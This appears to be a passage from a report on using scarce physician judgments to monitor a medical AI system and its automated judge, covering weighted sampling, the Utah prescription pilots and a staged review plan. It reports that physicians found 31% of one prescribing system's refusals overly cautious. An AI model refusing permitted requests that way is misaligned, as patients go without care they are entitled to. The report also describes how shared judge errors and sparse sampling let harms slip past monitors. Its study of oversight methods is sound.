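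$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[G_i+(H_i-G_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right].$$

The factor $1/\pi_i$ is an inverse-probability weight. A reply with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times if a physician reads it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. If the organiser has guessed wrongly about where the judge makes mistakes, the margin of error widens but the estimate stays unbiased.

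For a fixed number of physician marks, the margin is smallest when the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. Suppose the judge is unsure about a tenth of the replies and disagrees with physicians on 22% of those, but on only 2% of the rest. Its overall disagreement is still 4%. The best way to use 200 judgments is then:

| Judge's confidence | Replies | Disagreement with physicians | Chance of selection | Expected number read | Weight |
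|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 22% | 2.7% | 54 | 37 |
| High | 18,000 | 2% | 0.8% | 146 | 123 |

The standard error falls from 1.4 points to 1.2, the same as if physicians alone had marked about 580 replies. Most of the sample still comes from the confident group because that group is so large and each mistake in it counts for more.

A reply with a very small chance of selection can distort the estimate if it is selected. If the organiser gave a reply a one-in-2,000 chance and a physician then found a mistake in it, that one mark would move the estimate by 10 percentage points. The organiser should therefore set a minimum chance for every reply. A later version of the method, by Li, Zrnic and Candès, mixes active with uniform sampling for cases where the judge's confidence is unreliable.

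These weights let an organiser use the same marks to train a classifier and to estimate the failure rate, provided the organiser converts the selection rule's scores into probabilities and draws cases at random according to them.

### What the judge costs, and results so far

Calling the judge also costs money, so the hospital has to decide how many replies it should grade. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best balance. If a judge's mark costs $c_g$ and a physician's costs $c_h$, and physicians read a random share $p$ of the replies that the judge grades, the best share is

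$$p^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E[(H-G)^2]}{\text{Var}(H)-E[(H-G)^2]}}.$$

With a judge at one cent per mark, a physician at $10 and the error rates above, $p^*$ is 2.8%, so for 200 physician marks the judge should grade about 7,100 replies. Grading the other 12,900 would cost $129 and lower the standard error from 1.44 points to 1.42. Spending that money on about 13 more physician marks instead would lower it to 1.40. When the judge's squared error comes close to the variance of the physicians' marks, $p^*$ is 100%, which means the judge isn't worth using.

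Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their methods on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between language models' answers. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 and set the sampling rule using comparisons of other models. Active sampling needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach an error of 5 points. But a majority vote of ten judgments by a Gemini model filled the expert's role, and the automated judge was a smaller model trained to predict that vote, so the result may not carry over to physicians.

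A second dataset had human marks on whether an answer was correct and supported by its source. Using the judge with a random sample helped there, but active sampling added fairly little. The judge's stated uncertainty didn't vary much between answers and was a poor guide to mistakes. The researchers also had people or the stronger model mark the first 200 cases in this experiment to estimate the quantities the formulas require. The hospital would have to use more than a quarter of its 720 judgments to do the same, although those marks would still count towards the estimate.

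Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted the idea to monitoring AI in health care, where a hospital may have several judges of different cost and quality. For each case, their method picks which judges to consult and how likely a clinician is to review it, then combines the judges' marks with weights that minimise the variance. They compared it with active inference using one judge:

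| Task | Reference answer | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI summary match the patient's lab results? | Errors that the researchers planted | About 10% |
| How common is an underactive thyroid? | Diagnoses in a public dataset | About 20% to 40% |
| Does the patient's record support each statement in a hospital summary? | Clinicians' verdicts | About 15% at the smallest budgets, none at the largest |

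Narrowing an interval by 10% would otherwise take about 23% more labels, and narrowing it by 40% would take nearly three times as many. The third task is the most relevant to the hospital, because clinicians had judged 13,070 statements written by people and by AI. The automated predictors in that test used only 17 simple features, such as a statement's length and position in the summary, so a judge that read the text might save more labels.

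Brawand and colleagues didn't count the marked cases needed to set up the system when calculating the savings. They warn that poor estimates of uncertainty could lead clinicians to review too few cases from some patient groups, which could hide a decline in those groups. The hospital could guard against this by setting a minimum sample for each group it cares about.

### Dividing training labels between models and people

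For training, an organiser can route easy cases to a model and hard ones to people. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *COACT* with preference pairs on questions in mathematics and physics. The model in training answered each question eight times, and the researchers measured consistency as the share of attempts with the same final answer. They paired the most common answer with the least common one and labelled the common one as better. If consistency was above a threshold, they usually accepted that label without checking it.

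In each of four rounds, an expert judge checked 300 pairs. Some were the pairs with the lowest consistency. Others, chosen to find confident mistakes, had high consistency but came from questions unlike those the model had already answered correctly. By the last round, 83% to 87% of the confident pairs chosen this way were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when the researchers picked the least consistent of the confident pairs.

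The table shows percentage accuracy after the fourth round. The fourth column gives the best result from three other rules for choosing which pairs to check.

| Model and test | Before training | Random pairs | Best other rule | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
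| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

Averaged over the two models, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on school mathematics, 8.2 on competition mathematics and 13.2 on physics. Xu and colleagues report a lead of 4 to 8 points over the strongest alternative, but in their own results the lead ranges from 0.3 to 4.8 points.

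The machine labels seem to account for that lead. Llama3-8B trained only on the pairs the expert judge had checked reached 36.4% on school mathematics, below the best other rule. Adding the model's own labels raised its score to 41.2%, and having it write new questions similar to ones it had answered correctly brought the score to 43.6%.

Xu and colleagues also derive a bound that shows when machine labels are worth adding. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them are wrong at random, each counts for about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of an expert label. At a 20% error rate, 3,000 machine labels count for as much as 1,080 expert labels, but at 40% they count for only 120. The bound doesn't cover systematic errors. If the machine labels always favour longer replies, adding more will train the system to write longer replies.

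The experiment used GPT-5, given the correct answers, as the expert judge and involved no people. Each question had a final answer that software could compare across attempts. A reply about chest pain has no such answer, so the hospital would have to run its automated judge several times to check whether the reply meets the standard, and send the reply to a physician if the verdicts differ.

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from medical images. GPT-4o labelled every case and estimated the chance that each label was wrong. The researchers replaced the labels it rated most likely to be wrong with the dataset's human labels, and adjusted the training to allow for the remaining errors. On questions about radiology images, a system trained only on machine labels was 61.0% accurate. Replacing 30% of the labels raised this to 67.7%, almost matching the 67.8%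 from human labels alone. Across six datasets, the method used 66% to 90% fewer human labels and usually came within 2 points of full human labelling.

The researchers set the human budget equal to the number of machine errors, which the hospital couldn't know beforehand. 30% is also far more than the 3.6% of replies its physicians can read. The hospital could also choose a better checker. In separate tests, a different model was usually better at finding errors than the model that had made them, and the best checker was typically the second-best labeller.

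Inverse-probability weights worked badly in training, where a few examples with enormous weights can dominate. On a set of car photographs, a system trained with weights based directly on the estimated chance of error was 11.5% accurate, compared with 86.0% when people checked every label whose estimated chance of error was above a threshold. The hospital should therefore use random selection with weights to measure its failure rate, and a threshold to choose which training labels to check.

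### Reviewing medical systems in use

Brawand and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of medical AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for checking their performance after release.

The most cautious design has a physician authorise every decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested this with AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, in randomised simulated consultations by text. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians held similar consultations under the same rule, which left individual advice to a supervising physician. The supervisors strongly preferred AMIE's consultations to the clinicians'. Clinicians normally give advice themselves, so the rule may have put them at a disadvantage. The preference also doesn't show how many of AMIE's mistakes the supervisors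 would catch.

Utah's prescription pilot reduces review in stages, but press accounts differ from the contract on when. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* both report that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract is the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It requires review for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take, as Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also reports.

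The contract also settles the conflicting accounts of the second phase by requiring physicians to review every decision in that phase, and 5% to 10% of renewals each month afterwards. The state can amend these terms in writing, so practice may change.

Even a perfect record in 250 cases is weak evidence. If a system makes serious errors at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is $(1-p)^{250}$. Setting this to 5% gives

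$$p=1-0.05^{1/250}\approx1.2\%.$$

A system that averages one serious error per 83 cases would have about a one in 20 chance of making none in a test of 250 cases. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

The difference between 250 overall and 250 per class matters because the contract's drug list has at least nine classes, from heart drugs to contraceptives. An even split would give each class about 28 patients. Finding no errors in 28 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 10%. With an uneven split, a class with few patients might get no review before the second phase.

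Utah set a numerical standard for Legion, another company with a prescription renewal pilot. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first test allows at most four disagreements. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time would pass it about one time in eight. If physicians mistakenly objected to 3% of sound decisions, even a flawless system would fail about seven times in eight. Having a second physician review each disagreement without knowing the first physician's verdict would reduce that risk.

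Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91% on recommended renewals would fall well short of Legion's standard. But in many of the disagreements, the reviewing physician had asked for more information, and in most of those cases a second physician thought it unnecessary. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from the disagreements as minor to moderate at most.

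Fierce Healthcare also reports that physicians considered 31% of the system's refusals overly cautious, which works out to about 9% of all requests. A company executive said Doctronic could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the reviews so far describe the system before tuning. The riskiest changes should restart the count of reviews, at least for the kinds of request they affect.

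Monthly sampling can miss rare harms. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are dangerous. A 5% random sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample in about 35%. The contract also provides for a language model to review every patient interaction. Doctronic could use that model to give suspicious renewals a higher chance of physician review. It could then weight each reviewed renewal by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimated monthly error rate unbiased.

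### Shared errors and drift

Suppose the AI system and the automated judge both learned an outdated dose, and it appears in 400 of the hospital's replies, or 2%. A random sample of 200 replies would include about four of these, and physicians would catch them. Prediction-powered inference would then give the hospital a failure rate that is right on average, but it wouldn't identify the other 396 potentially harmful replies that the judge passed.

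Shared errors also limit the savings. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite work by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showing that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, correction can't help more than doubling the number of expert labels would. Developers testing their newest model are often in this situation, since they may have nothing better to grade it with.

Drift is harder to notice. The correction is estimated from a sample for a particular judge, system and group of patients, and it can become wrong when any of them changes. If replies that the judge passes but physicians would fail have risen from 2% to 6% of all replies, last year's correction makes the failure rate look 4 points too low.

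The hospital can check for changes in the judge without new physician marks by keeping the replies that physicians have already marked and having the judge grade them again after every update. It does need new marks to notice changes in the system or its patients, and small monthly samples give only a rough warning. With 50 marks a month and a normal disagreement rate of 4%, an alarm set at five or more disagreements would go off by mistake in about one month in 20. If the rate rose to 10%, the alarm would go off in only slightly more than half of months.

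### Tasks where automated judges fall short

Automated judges may be much weaker where experts rely on judgment about what will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, where results may take years. A language model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again.

The researchers often disagreed at first, sometimes because one had misread a proposal. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for judgments made with strong confidence. Keeping only the 92 pairs with a large gap in scores raised estimated agreement to 77%. The test therefore covers the clearer choices, and researchers would agree less on a random pair.

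The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most models did about as well as chance. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on those tests evidently hadn't carried over to this one.

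A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both people's and models' judgments, so the scores are better evidence about quick judgments than about the best that models can do. In a related task, *rTaste* (2026) had models propose experiments based on a new paper and choose among them. The models were worse at judging their own proposals than at writing them, although the study's auditors were also language models.

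At 60% accuracy on evenly balanced pairs, a model's choices have a correlation of only 0.2 with the researchers'. Prediction-powered inference would then make 200 expert judgments about as informative as 208 without the judge, so the judge would save developers very little of the experts' time.

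## Comparing expert scoring with case selection under one budget

Scoring specialists and selecting cases compete for the same expert judgments. The hospital uses seed questions to learn how far to trust each physician, which can make verdicts more reliable, while a selection rule changes which replies get a verdict.

| | Scoring specialists | Selecting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Seed questions with sound reference answers | A large pool and a model's predictions, preferably from several models with different weaknesses |
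| Costs | Judgments on seeds, plus an expert's time to write them | Computing time, and longer reading if the selected cases are hard |
| Assumes | Specialists differ in skill, and skill on the seeds carries over to real cases | Models are unsure where they are wrong, and specialists can settle those cases |
| Fails when | Luck decides the scores, or the whole panel makes the same mistake | Models share a confident error, or the selected cases have no clear answer |
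| Warning sign | Specialists change places in the ranking without a few of the seeds | Specialists overturn the models no more often than on random cases |

Sound reference answers are harder to find than they seem. In a study by Totakura and colleagues, all ten online workers disagreed with the official label on 89 of 3,000 news articles. One reported that currency traders and investors were unusually pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers labelled it "Business" and one "Sports", but the official label was "World". Most people would agree with the nine. No weighting of the workers could have recovered the official label, and using the article as a seed question would have penalised workers for sensible answers.

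### One scale for both

Suppose the hospital's automated judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of the 20,000 replies. Those are the informative replies, because a physician's mark can correct the judge. If the physicians mark 720 replies chosen at random, they will see about 72 informative ones. If a selector finds informative replies at three times the random rate, they will see about 216.

Suppose also that three of the six physicians are right 90% of the time and three are right 70% of the time, but the hospital doesn't know which. With 15 yes-or-no seeds each, the standard error of the difference between a stronger and a weaker physician's score is

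$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.7\times0.3}{15}}\approx0.14.$$

With 15 seeds per physician, the true difference of 0.2 is 1.4 standard errors, and the weaker physician would do at least as well as the stronger one about 12% of the time. These seeds use 90 of the 720 judgments. With 60 seeds each, the difference is 2.8 standard errors, but this uses 360 judgments, half the budget.

To compare the two approaches, we need to allow for the harm that wrong marks do. The discount that Xu and colleagues derived for machine labels works as a rough common scale. If $n$ judgments remain after the seeds, a share $q$ of them fall on informative replies, and each mark is right with probability $a$, the plan is worth

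$$V=n\,q\,(2a-1)^2$$

perfect marks on informative replies. A stronger physician's mark counts as 0.64 of a perfect one and a weaker physician's as 0.16. If the hospital treats all marks alike, each counts as 0.36, which comes from the average accuracy of 80%. Ideal weights raise this to 0.40, the average of 0.64 and 0.16.

| Plan | Judgments after seeds | Informative replies | Worth of each mark | Total worth |
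|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies, equal weights | 720 | 72 | 0.36 | 26 |
| 15 seeds each, then ideal weights | 630 | 63 | 0.40 | 25 |
| 15 seeds each, then only the three stronger physicians | 630 | 63 | 0.64 | 40 |
| 60 seeds each, then only the three stronger physicians | 360 | 36 | 0.64 | 23 |
| Selected replies, equal weights | 720 | 216 | 0.36 | 78 |
| Selected replies, 15 seeds each, then only the three stronger physicians | 630 | 189 | 0.64 | 121 |

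Weighting alone doesn't help enough here to justify the time spent on the seeds, even if we generously assume that 15 seeds reveal everyone's true accuracy. Scores help more when the hospital uses them to decide who does the work, but the three stronger physicians would then have to work almost 19 hours each instead of ten. That might be possible if the hospital pays by the hour, but not if it borrows ten hours from each of six colleagues.

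Case selection does far better in the table, but only because the calculation assumes a threefold advantage. Experiments that compared selected cases with random ones often found a much smaller advantage or none.

### When the ranking reverses

Scoring the physicians and giving the work to the best three multiplies the value of the budget by 1.56. Case selection beats that only if the selector finds informative replies more than 1.56 times as often as chance. If physicians would correct the judge on 64% of replies, perhaps because the judge is new to the field, even a perfect selector would do no better than 1.56 times chance, so selection could not beat scoring.

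Hard cases can also cancel the advantage. If the selector favours ambiguous replies, and physicians' average accuracy on them is 67% instead of 80%, the 216 selected replies are worth no more than the 72 from a random draw. If the selected replies also take eight minutes instead of five, physicians have time for only 450, and the advantage disappears once accuracy falls to 72%.

Scoring experts works better than selecting cases when some of the panel perform very badly. If three physicians are right 95% of the time and three are guessing, using only the good ones multiplies the budget's value by 3.5, compared with 3 for the selector. The difference is also much easier to detect with fifteen seeds, because the two groups' scores lie 3.2 standard errors apart. A short test is therefore worthwhile as protection against a physician who has misunderstood the task.

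A larger budget also favours scoring, because the seeds take the same number of judgments. With 7,200 judgments, 60 seeds each would take only 5% of the budget, and the gain from ideal weights would slightly outweigh the loss of those judgments. The hospital could also reuse the scores if the same physicians stayed on for later projects.

A rating on a five-point scale is harder to score than a yes-or-no mark because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the number of error rates to estimate grows with the square of the number of possible answers. For six physicians, that means 12 error rates in total on a yes-or-no question and 120 on a five-point scale. If the hospital needs estimates of only eight quantities, such as how many patients will act on a reply without seeing a doctor, it has no pool to select from, and seeds are the main way to improve the answers.

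### How selection changes the value of scores

Weights can change a verdict only when physicians disagree. In the earlier panel with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, following the strongest physician instead of the majority raises accuracy by about 3 percentage points across all replies. On the replies where the physicians disagree, it raises accuracy from 78% to 83%. Good weights therefore become more useful if a selection rule finds more of those replies.

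But the weights may be wrong for the hard replies. Suppose the strongest physician scored 90% on easy seeds but is right on only 70% of hard replies, like the other two. Following that physician would give 70% accuracy, while a simple majority would reach 78%, so the hospital would have used judgments on seeds and ended up with worse verdicts.

The remedy is to use seeds as hard as the selected replies, but reference answers are hardest to find for such replies. The hospital could plant a subtle error in the kind of reply the selector favours, or use records of difficult cases whose outcome later became clear. If it can do neither, it should weight all votes equally on the selected replies.

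### Choosing the case and the specialist together

Some methods treat the two choices as one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a reliability number $\beta$ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward gap between two answers is $g$, the judge prefers the first with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta g}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the judge is guessing. With a gap of 1, a judge with $\beta=1$ picks the better answer 73% of the time, and one with $\beta=2$ does so 88% of the time. In the earlier formula for what one judgment reveals, $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, this adds a factor of $\beta^2$. The method picks the pair and the judge that together add the most information, using a D-optimal design. The table shows the factor $\beta^2p(1-p)$ for two judges:

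| Reward gap | Less reliable judge ($\beta=1$) | More reliable judge ($\beta=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The more reliable judge is four times as informative when two answers are equally good, but less informative when one is clearly better. In that case, the more reliable judge almost always picks the better answer, so we learn little about the size of the gap. We learn more from the weaker judge's occasional mistakes, because they become rarer as the gap grows.

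Liu and colleagues' conclusion that lawyers shouldn't be the only people who judge answers about law goes too far for medicine. Their argument depends on weaker judges erring at random, but a layperson who mistakes a confident tone for good advice will make the same error every time. The hospital also cares more about which reply is better than about how much better it is. It can still use the formula as a reason to have its most reliable physicians judge the close calls.

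*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* derives a similar rule in a different way. Each case gets one label, and each person has a quota. To minimise the worst expected error rate, the organiser gives the most uncertain cases to the most accurate person until that person's quota is full, then the next most uncertain cases to the next most accurate person. In a batch of 60 replies, the hospital's most accurate physician would get the ten most uncertain. The full method, OLAS, also skips cases whose expected error rate exceeds a set limit.

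Three studies allow a direct comparison because they varied the choice of case and the choice of person separately:

| Test | Both at random | Chosen person only | Chosen case only | Both chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, simulation: error in the reward (lower is better) | 3.30 | 2.16 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Wu and colleagues, simulated experts: correct answers | 4.7% | 6.2% to 6.7% | 7.8% to 10.4% | 7.5% to 18.2% |
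| Liu and colleagues, ratings of chatbots: average human score of the chosen answer | 68.7 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, music genres: F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 | 0.650 | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.690 |

Choosing cases helped more than choosing people in the two simulations, but slightly less in the two tests that used real people's labels. For the chatbot ratings, choosing only the cases did slightly worse than random choice. The results may differ because simulated experts cope too easily with hard cases, but four comparisons are too few to be sure.

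The tests with real people also have gaps. The chatbot ratings record one preference per comparison, so they are weak evidence of how a different person would judge the same case. With larger batches, choosing only the person did no better than choosing at random. In the music test, 44 online workers had labelled so few of the clips that a statistical model had to supply most of the missing labels.

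These comparisons also leave out most of the labels needed to find out who is reliable. Liu and colleagues estimated reliability from existing preferences, which did not count toward their budget of 5,000 labels. In the music test, 589 labels on clips with known genres were used to score the workers, which left only about 390 for training by the study's budget formula. The hospital would have to take the judgments needed for such scores out of the same 720.

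*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* also reports tests with simulated labellers on five standard datasets. On four of them, giving uncertain cases to randomly chosen labellers produced worse classifiers than choosing the cases at random. OLAS did best on four datasets, sometimes by a very large margin, and nearly tied for first on the other. But the simulation counted a label as wrong when its expected error rate reached 0.2, and OLAS used the same threshold to decide which cases to skip. That gave OLAS an advantage it wouldn't have with real people, as the researchers partly acknowledge. In the music test, which had no shared threshold, OLAS did slightly worse than giving the most uncertain clips to the best workers.

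Earlier research focused on choosing whom to ask. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) found that, in a simulated conference-recommendation task, a system that chose whom to ask earned more reward than one that asked people at random. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) suggested combining the choice of person with a rule for choosing questions, as Liu and colleagues later did.

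### Matching questions to experts for $100

Wu and colleagues built their system, PU-ADKA, for biomedical questions. They used GPT-4o to write about 48,000 questions and answers from 2024 papers on sepsis and cancer immunity, keeping only questions that an older language model, Llama 2, couldn't answer. Twenty prolific authors served as simulated experts. Each labelled answer cost $0.10 to $0.50, and answers cost more from experts who had published in more influential journals.

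The system first learns which expert suits which question. If a question comes from an expert's own paper, the pair counts as a good match. All other pairs count as unknown, not as bad matches, because a cancer researcher may well be able to answer a question about sepsis. Ten software agents then pick pairs of questions and experts. If several experts compete for a question, it goes to the one with the best match, and experts who have already answered many questions become less likely to be picked. The agents learn from a shared reward:

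$$\text{reward}=\frac{\text{improvement in the model}\times\text{variety of the questions}}{\text{cost of the answers}}$$

Variety is the sum of each question's distance from the most similar one already chosen, so two questions about the same mechanism add less variety than two about different ones.

Wu and colleagues compared PU-ADKA with combinations of simpler rules, using GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model's answer captured the reference answer. On average, the five rules for selecting questions added 3.0 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how the researchers chose the experts. Choosing the cheapest or best-matched expert added 0.9 to 2.1 points. Correcting for answer length reduced both gains to about a point or less, which is close to the variation between runs. PU-ADKA reached 18.2%, compared with 14.2% for the best combination of simpler rules and 22.1% for a model trained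 on every available answer.

With the same rule for selecting questions, $100 bought 1,000 answers from the cheapest expert or 508 from the best-matched experts. Either set produced a model that was right 12.1% of the time, so one answer from a well-matched expert was worth about two from the cheapest. PU-ADKA did better than the cheapest option with fewer answers (632).

Wu and colleagues also replaced two parts of the system, this time with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The full system scored 16.7%. It scored 13.3% when a simple measure of text similarity replaced the learned matching, and 14.2% when one agent replaced the ten. Both parts seem useful, but neither test removed expert matching or question selection entirely, so the comparison with simpler rules is better evidence of the relative value of matching and selection.

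The results differed in a trial with five real experts, a medical doctor and four PhD students. Selecting questions raised the score from 7.5% to 9.2% with randomly assigned experts. Also choosing the cheapest expert raised it to 11.4%, choosing the best-matched expert instead raised it to 12.5%, and PU-ADKA reached 15.2%. Here the choice of expert added more than the choice of question, perhaps because the team's knowledge was more uneven. The trial didn't include expert matching with random questions, and one small team is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

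The $100 budget is also artificial, because the prices reflected relative salaries and the experts did the work during their normal paid hours. At the advertised radiology rate, $100 would buy ten five-minute answers instead of 632. The hospital could make more use of the fact that experts' publications and specialties give some idea of who knows what, without using any judgments. It could send heart questions to a cardiologist at no extra cost, though a specialty doesn't guarantee good judgment.

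### One best judge or several ordinary ones

Across Totakura and colleagues' datasets, not just on the film plots, methods that bought several labels per text tended to beat methods that looked for the single best worker. On news articles, though, one of the single-worker methods was among the best.

On news articles, restricting the panel to its three most accurate workers greatly improved CEAL, a method that looks for the best worker. It slightly harmed ActiveLab, which combines several people's labels, because accurate workers charged more and the same money covered fewer texts. A hospital that pays all its physicians the same wouldn't have this problem, but it would still be limited by each physician's hours.

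Routing hard cases to the best physician can also make early scoring errors permanent. If a good physician is unlucky on ten seeds, she then gets only easy replies and has little chance to show she can judge hard ones. This is inefficient, and it becomes unfair if the scores are used to decide pay or promotion. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* suggests reserving a small part of the budget for cases outside each person's usual range. If the hospital instead trusts a physician too much, nobody else would catch her errors, because each case gets only one label.

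A physician's accuracy also changes during the day. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's dissertation, tested a system that ranks people by past accuracy, mood and fatigue before assigning each case. The system reduced labelling errors and, to a lesser extent, improved the trained model's accuracy. The people were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue and mood affect accuracy, so the results don't show how large these effects are in physicians. The hospital can keep sessions short and mix hard and easy replies to get some of the benefit without tracking anyone's mood. Otherwise, a physician who judges all the selected replies at the end of a session may look worse than a colleague who judges them first.

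### Using disagreements to improve the criteria

A judgment on a hard case can also help improve the instructions an automated judge follows. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, using transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Six language models used an early version of the instructions to sort 6,595 tutor remarks into 30 categories. The researchers selected remarks on which the models disagreed and tried three ways of using two experts' time. A language model then revised the instructions.

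| How the experts helped | Hours per expert | Accuracy with the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0 | 53.4% |
| Edited a model's proposed changes | 0.9 | 53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about the rules | 3.0 | 60.5% |
| Labelled 60 remarks each and gave reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Revised the instructions themselves over six months | Not stated | 57.8% |

Labelling and explaining 120 hard cases improved the instructions more than six months of weekly meetings did. But both experts knew the task well from those meetings, so a new team shouldn't expect the same result from a few hours' work. All three methods also started from disagreements between models, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of cases contributed. For the second row, the experts reviewed only 12 categories, and the model's own changes were kept for the rest.

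Still, writing down reasons is a promising use of experts' scarce time. Each remark takes under three minutes, and a better rule affects every later case. If the hospital's physicians explain why a reply about ibuprofen should have included a question about kidney disease, the automated judge can apply that rule to thousands of other replies.

### A staged plan for the 720 judgments

The hospital could combine these ideas in the following plan, which nobody has tested. The shares are a reasoned proposal for a hospital that wants to measure its failure rate, find dangerous replies and improve its automated judge.

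| Stage | Judgments | Per physician | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 60 | 10 | Find unclear criteria |
| Seeds | 60 | 10 | Find misunderstandings and careless work |
| Random share | 180 | 30 | Measure the failure rate |
| Selected share | 300 | 50 | Find the judge's errors and dangerous replies |
| Second opinions | 120 | 20 | Check verdicts that could change a decision |

Before the pilot, someone other than the physicians should check the criteria for gaps. *Thomson* (2026) recommends doing this before experts spend time on calibration, because many gaps recur across fields. All six physicians then do the dry run on ten shared replies, giving a reason for each verdict. These should be replies on which several automated judges disagree, since those are likely to expose unclear rules. Ten replies are too few to find every problem, but a second round would require another 60 judgments.

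The seeds come after the hospital has revised the criteria, so that a low score doesn't just reflect a badly worded rule. Half of each physician's ten seeds should be unsafe replies. If the hospital follows up on any score of six or less, it will catch 83% of physicians who are guessing, but it will also flag 1% of those who are right 90% of the time and 12% of those who are right 80% of the time. The hospital should therefore respond to a low score with a conversation and a few more seeds, and shouldn't exclude anyone because of one test. It also shouldn't use these scores as voting weights.

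One physician judges each reply in the random share. If 23% fail by this panel's own standard, 180 replies give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The sample should also include about nine replies from any group of shared, confident errors that makes up 5% of the pool. Random selection keeps the statistics simple. Methods for calculating valid margins of error remain largely undeveloped when organisers choose cases as they go and judges differ, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

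The selected share is the largest because finding the judge's errors offers the biggest potential gain. The physicians could work through it in five batches of 60. Each batch would contain 40 replies on which the automated judges disagree, chosen to prioritize serious symptoms and limit near-duplicates, and 20 found by searching for replies similar to known dangerous ones. Where possible, each physician should get questions from their own specialty.

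After two batches, the hospital should check whether selection is working. Suppose physicians overturn the automated judge on 10% of the random replies and 30% of the 80 doubtful ones. That difference is 3.6 standard errors, so it's unlikely to be luck, but a difference between 10% and 15% would be only about one standard error. If selection shows no clear advantage, the hospital should draw the rest of this share at random from questions about serious symptoms. It should also time the work, because at eight minutes per reply the 25 hours set aside for this stage would cover only about 187 replies.

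Forty of the second opinions should go to replies from the random share, as a rough check on how often the physicians disagree. The other 80 should go to verdicts that a second opinion could change and that could do serious harm if wrong, such as a pass for a reply about chest pain. If the first two physicians disagree, a third can decide, and that opinion counts toward the same allowance. If they disagree about how cautious a reply should be, the hospital should set a rule instead of asking more physicians.

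How a hospital divides its judgments should depend on its purpose. A hospital that only wants to know its failure rate should move the 300 selected judgments to the random share, which would narrow the margin of error from about 6 percentage points to 4. A hospital that already has a good estimate of the rate could cut the random share to 60 and spend the other 120 judgments on searching for dangerous replies. The random share would then include only about three examples of a shared error that affects 5% of the pool. The hospital should therefore make this cut only if it has another way to notice such errors, such as patients' complaints.
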